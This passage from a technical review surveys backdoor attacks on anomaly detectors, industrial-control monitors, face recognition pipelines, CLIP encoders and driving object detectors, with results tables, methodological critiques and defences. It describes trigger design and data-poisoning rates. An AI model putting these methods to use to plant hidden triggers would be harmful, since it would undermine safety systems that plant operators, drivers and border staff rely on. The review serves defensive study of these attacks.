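| Missed by the clean detector | 99.9% | 97.2% | 86.5% | 64.2% | 39.0% | 14.2% |

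An attacker who needs only one or two abnormal entries gains almost nothing from the backdoor. It becomes useful at five or six, where Cheng and Yuan report that the backdoored detectors still missed most of the sequences.

The attack is also narrower than the phrase "any anomaly containing the triggers" in their threat model suggests. All 10,000 attack sequences in the test come from the same 50 originals the provider used in training. To use the backdoor, an intruder must make the machine log the other 34 entries of one of those sequences, in order, with the malicious actions falling on the six blind positions. This is much harder than triggering an image classifier's backdoor by sticking a square on a sign.

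The experiments also don't show what effect the altered sequences would have without the changed loss, because Cheng and Yuan set α and β to zero one at a time but not both together.

### BadSAD changes the loss for images

Cheng and colleagues did include that comparison in their work on images later the same year. Their attack, BadSAD, is a backdoor for DeepSAD, and they call it the first against an image anomaly detector. The attacker again controls the whole training process. The trigger is four white squares, one in each corner, which the attacker adds to a small portion of the normal images without changing their labels.

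Left alone, DeepSAD may push anomalies so far from the centre that the trigger cannot bring them back. Cheng and colleagues therefore add two terms that rearrange the points. Distribution alignment is meant to keep triggered normal images close to the ordinary normal ones, and anomalies far enough away to be flagged but near enough for the trigger to reach. It compares directions using the cosine, which is 1 for two points in the same direction from the origin and −1 for opposite directions:

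L_DA = max{cos(normal, abnormal) − cos(normal, triggered) + m, 0}

Here m is a margin, unrelated to the number of labelled images. Distribution concentration packs the triggered normal images into one tight cluster and the labelled anomalies into another, by adding each group's average squared distance from its own centre. A tight cluster of triggered images makes the trigger easier to learn, and a tight cluster of anomalies keeps stray ones from drifting into the accepted region. The full loss is

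L′ = L + α·L_DA + β·L_DC

Plots of the network's features for MNIST showed that both terms were needed. The alignment term alone moved the triggered anomalies towards the centre but spread out the normal images, while the concentration term alone produced neat clusters that stayed apart. With both terms, the triggered anomalies were near the centre.

The formula does not quite match this explanation. Cheng and colleagues set m to 2. Since a cosine lies between −1 and 1, the alignment loss reaches zero only when anomalies point in exactly the opposite direction from normal images, and it keeps pushing them apart until then. A cosine also ignores distance, so the points (1, 0) and (10, 0) have a cosine of 1 although they are 9 apart. The loss therefore can't by itself keep anomalies within reach of the trigger. The attack succeeds, but the reason is less certain.

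### What poisoned data achieves alone

The tests used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Each of the ten classes in a dataset served in turn as the normal class, with the other nine as anomalies. Training used 4,000 unlabelled normal images, 500 labelled normal ones and 500 labelled anomalies. Each attack success rate was measured on 500 anomalies with the trigger added.

The comparison includes a clean DeepSAD model and two attacks that poison the data but leave the loss unchanged. One uses BadSAD's clean-label images. The other follows BadNets and puts the trigger on anomalies labelled as normal. These are the average success rates, with the AUC on clean images in brackets:

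| Dataset | Clean model | Clean-label data | Dirty-label data (BadNets) | BadSAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0% (97.6%) | 4.3% (98.0%) | 84.8% (98.5%) | 97.1% (96.2%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 26.6% (77.4%) | 54.6% (77.7%) | 71.0% (72.4%) | 86.7% (67.5%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.3% (94.1%) | 18.5% (93.4%) | 80.1% (94.2%) | 92.9% (91.0%) |

Poisoned data alone can plant the backdoor if the supplier can place triggered anomalies among the normal examples. In Cheng and colleagues' BadNets experiments, this achieved most of BadSAD's effect without changing the training procedure, and on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST it did not lower the AUC on clean images. Cheng and colleagues conclude from the clean-label results that poisoned data is not sufficient, but the BadNets results contradict this as a general claim.

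The example with machine parts suggests why the labels matter so much. The loss for an image labelled normal is its squared distance d² from the centre, so training pulls the image inwards with a strength proportional to 2d. For a triggered picture of a sound part at a distance of 0.5, the pull is 1, and the network has little left to learn from it. For a triggered picture of a cracked part at a distance of 5, falsely labelled normal, the pull is 10. The network can most easily reduce that loss, without also pulling in the clean cracked parts, by responding to the trigger.

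On CIFAR-10, the detector performs poorly even without an attack. The clean model already accepts 26.6% of the triggered anomalies, so an attack's success rate overstates its effect. Over that baseline, clean-label data adds 28 percentage points, dirty-label data 44 and BadSAD 60. Weak detection may also explain why clean-label poisoning works better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. If many anomalies already lie just outside the accepted region, a weak trigger can move them into it.

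BadSAD also lowers the CIFAR-10 detector's AUC from 77.4% to 67.5%, which removes more than a third of its advantage over chance. With birds as the normal class, the AUC is only 60.9%. A customer who could compare these results with a clean model or a published benchmark would have reason to reject the backdoored detector.

In another test, Cheng and colleagues placed a white sticker in the wrong position on the anomalies. If the model has learned the specific trigger, the misplaced sticker should rarely get an anomaly accepted as normal. Averaged over the ten classes, it got 4% of anomalies accepted on MNIST and 6% on Fashion-MNIST, but 46% on CIFAR-10. With cats as the normal class, the misplaced sticker got 74% of anomalies accepted and the real trigger 76%, so the learned trigger accounts for hardly any of that result. In seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, a single square of the real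 trigger also got more anomalies accepted than all four squares together. The evidence for a specific backdoor is strong on the two simple datasets but much weaker on colour photographs, which are closer to what an inspection camera records.

The results for two other baselines, Blended and WaNet, are best ignored because they are nearly identical. In 27 of the 30 experiments, the two attacks have the same AUC and the same success rate to two decimal places. Blended overlays a faint pattern on the whole image, while WaNet warps the image slightly, so they should produce different models. Someone may have entered one attack's results twice.

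The amount of poison is also unclear. It is described only as "a small portion" of the normal images, so the 71% to 85% results for dirty-label data don't show how many false examples a supplier would need.

### Why moving the threshold did not help

An operator might defend against BadSAD by lowering τ to shrink the accepted region. If triggered anomalies lie just inside the boundary, a slightly lower τ would catch them and reject few normal images. Cheng and colleagues tested this defense by multiplying τ by factors from 0 to 2.

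Lowering the threshold did not stop the attack, because the triggered anomalies lay well inside the boundary. The attack still succeeded more than 87% of the time on MNIST when the threshold was multiplied by any factor tested from 0.3 to 1.1. Its success rate was above 70% on CIFAR-10 for factors from 0.5 to 1.1, and above 93% on Fashion-MNIST for factors from 0.5 to 1.9. Because the score is a squared distance, a factor of 0.3 shrinks the radius to about 55% of its original length. In the example with machine parts, a triggered crack has the same score as the sound part, 0.25, so any threshold that rejects the crack also rejects the sound part.

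In this test, Cheng and colleagues report that the AUC changed with τ, although a true AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. They may have calculated it from the accept-or-reject decisions, which gives the average of the share of normal images classified correctly and the share of anomalies classified correctly. If the main results use the same calculation, the clean figures in brackets above describe performance at a single threshold and are not comparable with AUCs from other papers.

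### Industrial control systems

Slow poisoning of water-plant detectors requires the attacker to know the sensor readings in advance. *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Walita, Erba and colleagues, 2023) uses a backdoor to avoid this requirement. The target is an autoencoder trained only on normal data from BATADAL, a dataset based on a medium-sized water distribution network. The attacker can add or change training rows, but doesn't need to change the loss.

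The trigger is a combination of on and off states for the network's 12 monitored pumps and valves. Of the 4,096 possible combinations, 4,008 never occur in the training data. The attacker takes normal rows, keeps their sensor readings and replaces the pump and valve states with one of these unused combinations. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct such rows well. Later, the attacker tampers with the plant and reports the same false combination to the detector, hoping it will accept whatever the sensors show.

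The detector caught 99.9% of a set of attack rows before poisoning. A backdoor using randomly chosen combinations lowered this to 61.0% when the attacker added rows amounting to 5% of the training set, and to 49.5% when the attacker altered 10% of the existing rows. The strongest version of the attack, which searches for an effective combination, lowered detection to 30.3% in one lucky run, but the rate was between 44% and 55% over ten random seeds.

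Walita and colleagues report that the strongest version of the backdoor lowered average detection of the 14 attacks in BATADAL from 58% to 19%. These are the best results they observed for each attack, and they vary widely. Detection of one attack fell from 100% to 7%, while detection of another fell only from 89% to 84%. Even with no trigger present, the backdoored detector performed worse on the original test data, catching 46.5% of attack rows instead of 59.7%.

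As with BATOD, a control is missing, because Walita and colleagues tested the clean autoencoder only on rows without triggers. The strongest version of the attack finds its trigger combination of pump and valve states with methods from evasion attacks, which need no poisoning. Overwriting those states could also remove signs of an attack on the pumps. A random unused combination would more likely raise a clean detector's anomaly score than lower it, so the results for random combinations are better evidence of a learned backdoor.

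On the SWaT water-treatment data, slow poisoning made for one attack hid a different attack in 26 of 42 pairings. Attempts to reach comparable performance on BATADAL failed.

A more recent attack on SWaT trains the detector to accept a false relationship between two of the plant's flow meters, whose readings normally rise and fall together. In *Embedding Semantic Backdoors into Anomaly Detection Models in Industrial Control Systems*, presented in December 2025, Kim, Kim and Euom altered about 100,000 of 449,919 samples so that the two readings moved in opposite directions, and left the labels unchanged. After retraining on most of the altered samples, the detector accepted the reversed pattern as normal 68.5% of the time. Its overall accuracy fell from 96.9% to 88.2%, and the share of anomalies it missed rose from 5.0% to 13.4%.

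The backdoored detector misses more than twice as many anomalies as the clean one, so Kim and colleagues' description of it as performing normally is too favorable for a safety system. Their trigger is the anomaly itself. The detector learns to treat a broken relationship between two meters as normal, and the experiment doesn't test whether that pattern would hide other anomalies. In this respect, the attack resembles the relabelled hidden class more than BadNets.

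Other backdoor research on time series has mostly addressed tasks other than anomaly detection. *TimeGuard* (2026) describes earlier work as mainly about classifying whole series, with the first attack on forecasting in 2024, and *BadTime* (2025) extends such attacks to long-term forecasts. *TrojanTime* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has a trained classifier but none of its training data, and who trains it further on substitute data made from an unrelated dataset. The forecasting attacks could matter to anomaly detection because some detectors flag readings that differ from a forecast. If a trigger made the forecast match the attacker's false readings, these detectors would have no difference to flag, although none of these papers appears to have tested this.

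### Weld inspection and network intrusion

A factory or network operator with enough labelled anomalies can train an ordinary classifier to label data as normal or abnormal. The attacker then has a target class again, and the original BadNets attack applies.

In *An Illumination Based Backdoor Attack against Crack Detection Systems*, Huo, Schmies and colleagues (2025) attacked a classifier that looks for cracks in video of laser welding. The trigger is a round patch of simulated light, which could pass for a stray reflection in a workshop. In the dirty-label version, they added the light to frames with cracks and labelled them crack-free. With about 2% of the training set poisoned, the classifier missed up to 94.3% of cracked frames with the light. It still classified 98.9% of clean frames correctly, compared with 99.3% without poisoning. In the clean-label version, the miss rate reached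 94.9%, but the attack required poisoning about 40% of the training set and altering the contrast of those frames. The difference between the two versions is consistent with the DeepSAD results.

The dirty-label attack was less effective with the patch of light in a corner instead of the centre, succeeding on 46% to 67% of the cracked frames. The results don't include a clean classifier tested on the lit frames, and a bright patch in the middle of the picture might hide a crack from any classifier. In the example video, the attack delayed the alarm but didn't prevent it. The dirty-label version delayed it by a little over 120 frames, which is about 0.16 seconds, or 2.6 millimetres of weld, at 778 frames per second and a welding speed of one metre per minute.

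The largest effect comes from network intrusion detection. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on summaries of network connections, some from simulated attacks. Each packet carries a time-to-live value, which limits how many more routers it may pass through. In the clean data, the highest value in a connection was always between 62 and 64. The researchers set this maximum to 66 in the poisoned examples and relabelled the malicious ones as benign.

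The backdoored classifier recognised 91.3% of malicious connections without the trigger and 5.2% with it. When the trigger also set the lowest value to 61, the rate fell from 90.9% to zero. After Høyheim and colleagues removed some of the weights leading from the time-to-live fields, the classifier again recognised more than 90% of the triggered connections, so the values alone do not disguise an attack. This test only partly replaces the proper control, which here too would be to test a clean classifier on the same triggers.

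This trigger is also practical, because an intruder can set the value in the packets they send. But the 1% poisoning rate makes the attack look less demanding than it is. The researchers divided the poisoned examples equally between benign and malicious connections, and only about 3% of the connections are malicious. If "equally" means half and half, roughly one in six malicious training examples carried a false label.

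## Backdoors in face recognition and other systems that match embeddings

Face recognition also relies on distances, but between the embeddings of two faces rather than between one input and a fixed centre. A passport gate, for example, compares the traveller with the photograph in the passport. The network could not have been trained on every traveller, so nearly everyone who uses the gate is an unknown class. BATOD's test on photographs of public figures, where the AUC fell from 97.9% to 2.7%, involved a different problem, because BATOD attacks a classifier with a fixed list of classes.

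### Matching people who were not in the training data

A network called the feature extractor turns each picture of a face into an embedding, a vector that often has several hundred numbers. Developers train it on labelled pictures of thousands of people, usually with a large-margin loss, which pulls pictures of the same person together and separates different people by a set margin. The network learns which features tell faces apart, so it can also place people it has never seen. To enrol someone, the system stores the embedding a of one picture. Later it compares a new picture's embedding b with a by their cosine similarity:

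cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The faces match if the similarity reaches a threshold. If a face matches nobody enrolled, the system rejects it as unknown.

Suppose embeddings consist of only two numbers and the threshold is 0.5. Anna's stored embedding is (0.8, 0.6). A new picture of her gives (0.6, 0.8), with a similarity of 0.96, so it matches. A stranger's picture gives (−0.6, 0.8), with a similarity of 0, so the system rejects it. If a trigger moved the stranger's embedding to (0.96, 0.28), the similarity would be 0.94 and the system would identify the stranger as Anna.

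Two error rates describe such a system:

- **False match rate (FMR):** the share of pairs of different people that the system matches.
- **False non-match rate (FNMR):** the share of pairs of the same person that it fails to match.

In a small example, four pairs of the same person score 0.96, 0.81, 0.62 and 0.44, and five pairs of different people score 0.55, 0.31, 0.20, 0.05 and 0. At a threshold of 0.5, the FNMR is 25% and the FMR is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.7 lowers the FMR to zero but raises the FNMR to 50%. Researchers often fix the FMR at a low value, such as 1 in 1,000, and report the FNMR at that threshold. As with accuracy, neither rate reveals a backdoor if the test pictures don't contain the trigger.

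*Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the attack with pictures of the actors Bruce Lee and Rowan Atkinson. Two pictures match if the distance between their embeddings is below 0.25. In a backdoored network, Lee's picture is 1.32 from Atkinson's without the trigger and 0.19 with it, so the trigger makes the system mistake Lee for Atkinson. The triggered picture is 0.87 from Lee's own picture, so the system no longer recognises him as Lee.

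### Why closed-set backdoors carry over badly

Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, tested whether backdoors designed for classifiers still work when the system matches embeddings. The attacker plants the backdoor while training the network to tell a limited number of people apart, and the system then uses the network's embeddings for matching. These are some of the results for a hat trigger, at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1% on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test set. For triggered faces, the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share that fails to match the target identity, so a lower FNMR means a more successful attack.

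| Network | People in training | FNMR, clean faces | FNMR, triggered faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 5 | 92.7% | 89.5% |
| FaceNet | 100 | 44.6% | 71.6% |
| ArcFace | 5 | 97.9% | 72.8% |
| ArcFace | 100 | 41.0% | 26.4% |
| MagFace | 5 | 97.8% | 98.8% |
| MagFace | 100 | 53.8% | 86.3% |

Even the best of these networks fails to recognise 41% of genuine pairs, so a customer would probably reject it before anyone used the trigger. The triggers are also unreliable. The hat works fairly well on ArcFace, but with a red square, MagFace's AUC on triggered faces in LFW was only 49% to 58%, close to chance.

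A likely reason for the poor results on clean faces is that a network trained to separate five people can ignore most of the features that distinguish everyone else. The errors fall as the number of people grows, which fits this explanation. But a hundred people is still very few compared with the more than 10,000 in CASIA-WebFace, the training set that Unnervik and colleagues used. The experiments show that backdooring a small classifier ruins its embeddings, but they don't show whether false labels would work in a training set of realistic size.

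Some of the individual figures are also wrong. When the trigger is sunglasses worn in the picture, FaceNet's FNMR on triggered faces from the WebFace dataset rises from 62.5% to 65.9% as the allowed FMR is raised from 0.1% to 1%, but a looser threshold can't cause more failures to match. Several of the FaceNet values in that set are identical to ArcFace's, so someone probably copied them into the wrong rows.

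Voth and colleagues propose a training loss, the Feature Stabilized Trigger Loss, to plant a backdoor without this damage. Dane's bachelor's thesis, *Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2023), describes an earlier version with two parts. One rewards normal behaviour when the trigger is absent, and the other rewards malicious behaviour when it is present. In the example with Anna, the first part would keep her ordinary pictures together and the stranger's ordinary pictures away from them, while the second would pull the stranger's triggered pictures towards hers. A network that learned the trigger but stopped recognising people would still have a high loss.

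Dane calls the method highly effective, and Voth and colleagues tested theirs with physical and digital triggers on two large datasets. However, the attacker must change both the data and the training loss, according to *SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025, revised January 2026), a study of complete face recognition systems. A firm that trains the network for a customer could do this, but someone who only supplies pictures could not.

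### Poisoned data can be enough

Le Roux and colleagues then showed that an attacker can plant such a backdoor by poisoning only the training data. They added a trigger to pictures of random people and labelled all of them as one target identity. Training pulls the embeddings of these pictures together, so the network learns to map faces with the trigger to their own region of the embedding space.

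The attacker uses the region in two steps. First, an accomplice whom the system is supposed to accept enrols while wearing the trigger. Then anyone who wears the same trigger has an embedding in the same region and matches the accomplice. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know at training time who will be enrolled, but the enrolment process must let someone wear the trigger.

With 5% of the training pictures poisoned, the attack matched close to 100% of triggered pairs across five network designs, counting only the networks that trained successfully. Their errors on clean faces were similar to those of networks without a backdoor. Le Roux and colleagues used thousands of identities and started from networks that already recognised faces well. The contrast with the table above supports the view that the small number of people was a large part of the problem there.

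For one design, they lowered the poisoning rate to 0.05% and still matched at least 99.5% of triggered pairs on seven test sets. At 0.01%, the success rate fell to between 0.4% and 4.2%. They attribute the drop to the network forgetting the trigger between poisoned pictures. The network processed 1,024 pictures at a time, so on average a poisoned picture would appear in every second batch at the higher rate and in every tenth at the lower one. If they are right, the rate matters as well as the number of poisoned pictures. They didn't vary the size of the training set, so the experiment can't separate the two.

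Clean-label poisoning, which added the trigger only to pictures of the target identity, was less reliable. One network matched 4.1% of triggered pairs when the trigger was a small patch and 97.5% when it was a large mask. The stated clean-label poisoning rate of 30% probably refers to the target's pictures, since one person among thousands could hardly account for 30% of the whole dataset.

An attack that needed no accomplice would be more dangerous. Le Roux and colleagues tried to build one by training a trigger that matches many people who enrolled normally, but its success rate never exceeded 15.2% when the extractor was tested alone. The highest rates came from networks that had trained poorly.

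### One compromised network in a chain of three

A complete face recognition system runs a detector and an antispoofer before the feature extractor. The detector finds the face and marks landmarks such as the eyes, which software uses to crop and straighten the picture. The antispoofer then tries to reject printed photographs and replayed videos, and only faces that pass reach the extractor. Le Roux and colleagues combined two detectors, two antispoofers and five extractors into 20 pipelines, and tested 15 attack scenarios, most of which put a backdoor into one of the three networks.

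A backdoored detector can report a face where there is only a trigger, or misplace the landmarks so that the software straightens the face wrongly. A backdoored antispoofer accepts a printed photograph as a live person. Success for the whole chain, the survival rate, is the product of three shares: triggered faces that the detector finds, detected faces that pass the antispoofer, and remaining pairs of different people that the extractor matches. These are results for one pipeline:

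| Backdoored network | Trigger | Passed the antispoofer | Matched by the extractor | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector (misplaced landmarks) | wave pattern | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |
| Detector (invented faces) | patch | 58.3% | 99.7% | 58.1% |
| Antispoofer | wave pattern | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
| Antispoofer | glasses | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Antispoofer | patch | 43.3% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
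| Extractor | wave pattern | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |
| Extractor | patch | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| None | optimised mask | 24.9% | 97.1% | 23.6% |

Le Roux and colleagues conclude that a single backdoored network is enough to hijack a whole system. The table supports this for some triggers, but it also shows that a trigger can cause many false matches without a backdoor in the extractor. When only the antispoofer has a backdoor, the extractor still matches 89.6% of pairs of different people who both have the wave pattern over their faces, presumably because the pattern hides much of what distinguishes them.

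Combining the clean antispoofer's 79.4% with the clean extractor's 89.6% gives an estimated survival rate of about 67% for the wave pattern without any backdoor. Backdooring the extractor raises that only to 71.3%. The estimate is rough because the two figures come from different pictures, one set of live faces and one of spoofs. The patch results are much better evidence of a learned backdoor. A clean extractor matched 2.9% of pairs with a small patch, while the backdoored one matched 97.8% with a patch that was slightly larger relative to the face.

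The attack in the last row of the table, introduced by *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024), poisons the database of enrolled faces instead of the training data. One person enrols wearing a mask whose pattern makes unmodified networks give similar embeddings to everyone who wears it. In the pipeline above, the mask did slightly better than the patch did with a poisoned extractor. An attacker whose accomplice can enrol wearing a conspicuous mask may therefore not need to poison the training data. Poisoning would help when the attacker needs to avoid notice, because a small patch is less conspicuous than the mask.

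The baseline is also a problem, because the antispoofer rejects 96.0% of clean, live faces in the pipeline without any backdoor, although the same network had an equal error rate of only 2.8% when tested alone. A system that rejected nearly all its users would not stay in service. The patch's low survival rate of 19.8% mostly reflects this strict antispoofer, and the attack might do much better in a pipeline that admits genuine users. When Le Roux and colleagues added a network that screens out poor-quality images, the patch's survival rate rose to 51.3%, because the antispoofer accepted more of the remaining faces.

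They also tried a physical trigger, a beige sticky note held near the face. They poisoned an extractor with 20 photographs of the note and then tested ten people over two days. About 70% of attempts succeeded when both pictures came from the same day, but only about 20% when they came from different days. The lower figure is more relevant because an attacker would usually arrive some time after the accomplice enrolled. The trigger also failed when a hand covered two or more sides of the note or when someone had drawn a large circle on it.

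### Limiting the poison during training

Le Roux and colleagues recommend training extractors on large datasets with many identities and a cap on the number of pictures per identity. The attack gives all its poisoned pictures one label, so a cap limits how many the attacker can add. They also suggest testing antispoofers with defences from ordinary classification.

The same paper also proposes a training defence called Early Identity Pruning. A patch is easier to learn than the details of a face, so the network tends to learn the poisoned identity faster than the others. The developer tracks how well the network classifies each identity and, from the 500th batch onwards, removes the best-learned identity every 500 batches until ten have been removed. In tests on five extractor designs, the attack's success rate had fallen to zero by batch 3,000, and the networks recognised clean faces about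 as well as normally trained ones. The pruning also removed about nine unpoisoned identities.

The published pseudocode selects the identity with the lowest accuracy, which contradicts the description and would remove the wrong people. The defence also relies on a pattern that Le Roux and colleagues observed when training from scratch, but their main attacks fine-tuned networks that already worked. Those networks would recognise the innocent identities well from the start, so the poisoned identity might not stand out. A customer who receives a finished network can't use the method.

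### Comparing two networks

Unnervik and colleagues designed a defense that runs two face recognition networks on the same picture and compares their embeddings. If a trigger makes one network return someone else's embedding while the other still returns that of the person pictured, the disagreement reveals the attack. The networks can have different designs and training data, and the defender doesn't need to know which one to trust.

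The embeddings are not directly comparable, because each network arranges faces in its own way. The defender therefore trains a translator, a single linear layer that turns the first network's embedding e₁ into an estimate of the second's:

ê₂ = W e₁ + c

Training adjusts the matrix W and the vector c to maximise the cosine similarity between ê₂ and e₂, the second network's actual embedding of the same picture. This takes about 13,000 unlabelled faces and a few seconds on an ordinary graphics card. After training, the system flags a picture if the similarity falls below a threshold.

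To test the method, Unnervik and colleagues backdoored copies of FaceNet so that one specific person with the trigger would pass as another specific person. The attack succeeded 98.7% of the time on average when the trigger was a large checkerboard on the cheek, and 39.4% when it was a small square, with large differences between networks for the small square. They kept only the networks that scored at least 80% on both the attack and ordinary recognition, which left 23 with the large trigger and six with the small one. The table gives the share of triggered pictures that the check missed, at thresholds that falsely flag 0.1%, 1% or 5% of clean pictures. In each pair, the first network's embedding is translated into the second's.

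| Pair | Trigger | Missed at 0.1% | Missed at 1% | Missed at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored FaceNet, clean FaceNet | large | 43.3% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Backdoored FaceNet, clean InsightFace | large | 91.3% | 49.3% | 12.8% |
| Both FaceNet, both backdoored | large | 76.5% | 31.2% | 2.0% |
| Both FaceNet, both backdoored | small | 42.9% | 12.2% | 3.6% |

When set to flag 1% of honest users, the check missed an average of 22% of triggered pictures across all ten combinations of networks and triggers. Setting it to flag 5% of honest users catches most attacks, but sending that many people for further checks might be acceptable for a vault and not for an airport.

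At the 5% setting, clean pairs, which have no backdoor, also flagged 13% to 31% of the triggered pictures, so some of the detections may have had nothing to do with a backdoor. The trigger itself may disturb the two networks differently, or the pictures may be harder to translate because they came from a different dataset than the one used to set the thresholds. A test on clean pictures from the second dataset would separate these explanations. At the 1% setting, clean pairs flagged at most 4.2% of triggered pictures, so most of the detections there seem to come from the backdoor.

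The check can work when both networks have a backdoor, provided the backdoors differ. Le Roux and colleagues describe the method as needing at least one clean network, but the last two rows of the table contradict this. A trigger for one network's backdoor usually has little effect on the other network, so the two still disagree. If both backdoors used the same trigger and identities, the networks would agree on the wrong person and the check would find nothing.

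Unnervik and colleagues consider this difficult for an attacker, since the networks can come from different suppliers. But suppliers often train on the same public datasets. If one of those datasets were poisoned, two honest suppliers could independently produce networks with the same backdoor. A defender should therefore choose networks that come from different suppliers and were trained on different data. Le Roux and colleagues expect the check to work against their own attack, in which anyone can use the trigger, but they did not test it.

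### Backdoored image–text encoders

Many newer classifiers match pictures to words much as face recognition matches pictures to pictures. CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pretraining) has one encoder for images and one for text, trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. A developer can build a classifier without further training by comparing each picture with captions such as "a photo of a car". Multiplying the similarities by a constant and applying the softmax also gives an MSP score for rejecting unknown inputs.

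A backdoor in the encoders should in principle affect such a detector. If a trigger moved a sofa's embedding towards the caption "road sign", the MSP would rise just as it did when a trigger raised the "road sign" logit, and the system would accept the sofa.

The same backdoor could cause false acceptance in one detector and false rejection in another, because the attacker chooses the target before knowing what the encoder's users will build. If the target were "banana", the trigger would move a car's embedding towards a caption that is not on the street detector's list. The car might then be about equally similar to all four street captions, and the detector would reject it.

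As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tested an OOD detector built on a backdoored CLIP encoder. Research on backdoors in CLIP has mostly measured whether triggered images get the wrong label. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), for example, the attacker adds a trigger to training images and changes their captions, or adds it only to images whose captions already mention the target. The attack succeeds if the model assigns the target class to a triggered image. The paper uses outlier detection only to find the poisoned image-caption pairs. In the title of *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data*, "out-of-distribution" refers to the data the attacker uses to plant the backdoor, and the attacked models generate text from images.

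The closest evidence comes from *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), which concerns a provider who adapts CLIP to a customer's classes by learning the text prompts and leaves both encoders unchanged. The backdoor works by moving the text embeddings. Adding triggers to pictures from outside the customer's data left the image embeddings largely unchanged, but made the image-dependent tokens that go into the prompts form tight clusters, so the trigger affects unfamiliar pictures as well as familiar ones.

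The choice of score would probably matter a lot for this kind of backdoor. A detector that compares a picture with the captions would use the corrupted text embeddings and could accept a sofa with the trigger. A nearest-neighbour score that uses only the image embeddings should hardly change, because the image encoder is intact. It would lose this protection if the attacker had poisoned the image encoder.

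Even then, a triggered picture may look abnormal in some respects. Song et al. (2026), in *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP*, found a region of the embedding space where ordinary pictures stay close together and triggered ones deviate strongly. A detector that measured how close a picture was to ordinary ones in that region might reject a triggered picture of a sofa even if it closely matched "road sign".

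## What such attacks could do in driving and medical imaging

A wrong acceptance or rejection causes harm only when a person or another part of the system acts on it. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have traced a backdoor in an unknown-input detector to a collision or a missed diagnosis. Any estimate of the likely consequences therefore has to be based on how a car or a clinic would use such a detector, and on experiments with ordinary backdoors.

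### From an unfamiliar obstacle to a crash

In a typical driving system, an object detector draws a box around each object in a camera image and classifies the object. A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame, a prediction module estimates where each object will go, and a planner chooses the car's path. A check for unknown inputs can run just after the object detector and score the contents of each box. If the score is too low, the planner can slow down, keep its distance or prompt the driver to take over.

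False acceptance removes that caution. If the sofa is classified as a car, the prediction module may predict that it will keep moving, and the planner may brake too late. If it is classified as a road sign, the planner may treat it as standing beside the lane. The car might still stop if it has radar or lidar, which measure the distance to an object without having to identify it, but a car that relies on cameras alone lacks this backup.

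False rejection causes needless braking and handovers to the driver. A driver following closely may hit a car that brakes for no visible reason. During a handover at 100 km/h, the car travels about 139 metres in the five seconds a driver might need to look up and take the wheel. An attacker who put an out-trigger on one road sign in a busy street could make every affected car brake at the same spot.

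Some systems do not treat a low score as a warning. Object detectors propose many more boxes than there are objects and discard those in which no class scores high enough. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) point out in *BadDet+* that most detectors either have an explicit background class or treat a box with uniformly low class scores as background. An out-trigger that lowered all the class scores for a pedestrian could therefore make the detector discard the pedestrian's box, and the planner would get no warning. False rejection is the safer error only if the check for unknown objects also covers the boxes that the detector would otherwise discard.

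### Triggers on real signs and roads

Nobody appears to have tested an attack on rejection on a real road, but several groups have photographed physical triggers for ordinary backdoors. Dunnett and colleagues trained four object detectors on street images in which some traffic signs had a blue square, then tested them on photographs of real signs with a real blue square. In the earlier attacks they included, the attacker only alters the training data, for example by deleting the boxes around signs with the trigger. In their own attack, BadDet+, the attacker also controls training and adds a penalty whenever the detector recognises a sign with the trigger.

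The table gives the results on the real signs. The first percentage column shows the best result among three attacks that make signs vanish using only poisoned data. The last two columns are for BadDet, an earlier attack that relabels the signs instead.

| Detector | True sign missed, poisoned data only | True sign missed, BadDet+ | Attacker's sign reported, BadDet | True sign still reported, BadDet |
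|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 15.4% | 59.6% | 79.8% | 81.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 7.7% | 62.0% | 94.1% | 99.0% |
| DINO | 70.3% | 85.2% | 79.8% | 22.2% |
| YOLOv5 | 50.7% | 65.6% | 82.1% | 21.8% |

BadDet has an attack success rate of 94.1% on Faster R-CNN by the usual measure, which counts an attack as successful when the detector reports the attacker's sign. However, the detector still reports the true sign 99.0% of the time. A planner could treat two conflicting signs on one post as a warning, so the usual measure makes the attack look more dangerous than it is.

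The main results don't include a clean detector, so they don't show how many signs a detector would miss without an attack. One failed attack provides a partial baseline. Faster R-CNN trained under that attack missed only 0.5% of the real signs with the blue square, so the square itself hides almost none of them. Nearly all of the 62.0% missed under BadDet+ must therefore be due to the training.

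Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoned data alone is unreliable for planting such backdoors. This is true of FCOS and Faster R-CNN, but poisoned data alone made DINO miss 70% of the real signs and YOLOv5 miss 51%. On YOLOv5, BadDet also replaced signs more reliably than BadDet+ did.

Results on single photographs are hard to apply to a moving car, which films the same sign many times. A tracker might keep any sign detected in at least one of five frames. At YOLOv5's miss rate of 50.7%, it would miss only 3% of signs if misses were independent across frames, but 51% if the detector missed the same signs in every frame. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the true rate is probably closer to 51%, but only a test on video could measure it.

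None of these attacks had to get past a rejection step. Dunnett and colleagues left out images containing the "other-sign" class, the closest thing in the dataset to unknown signs, because the classes were severely imbalanced.

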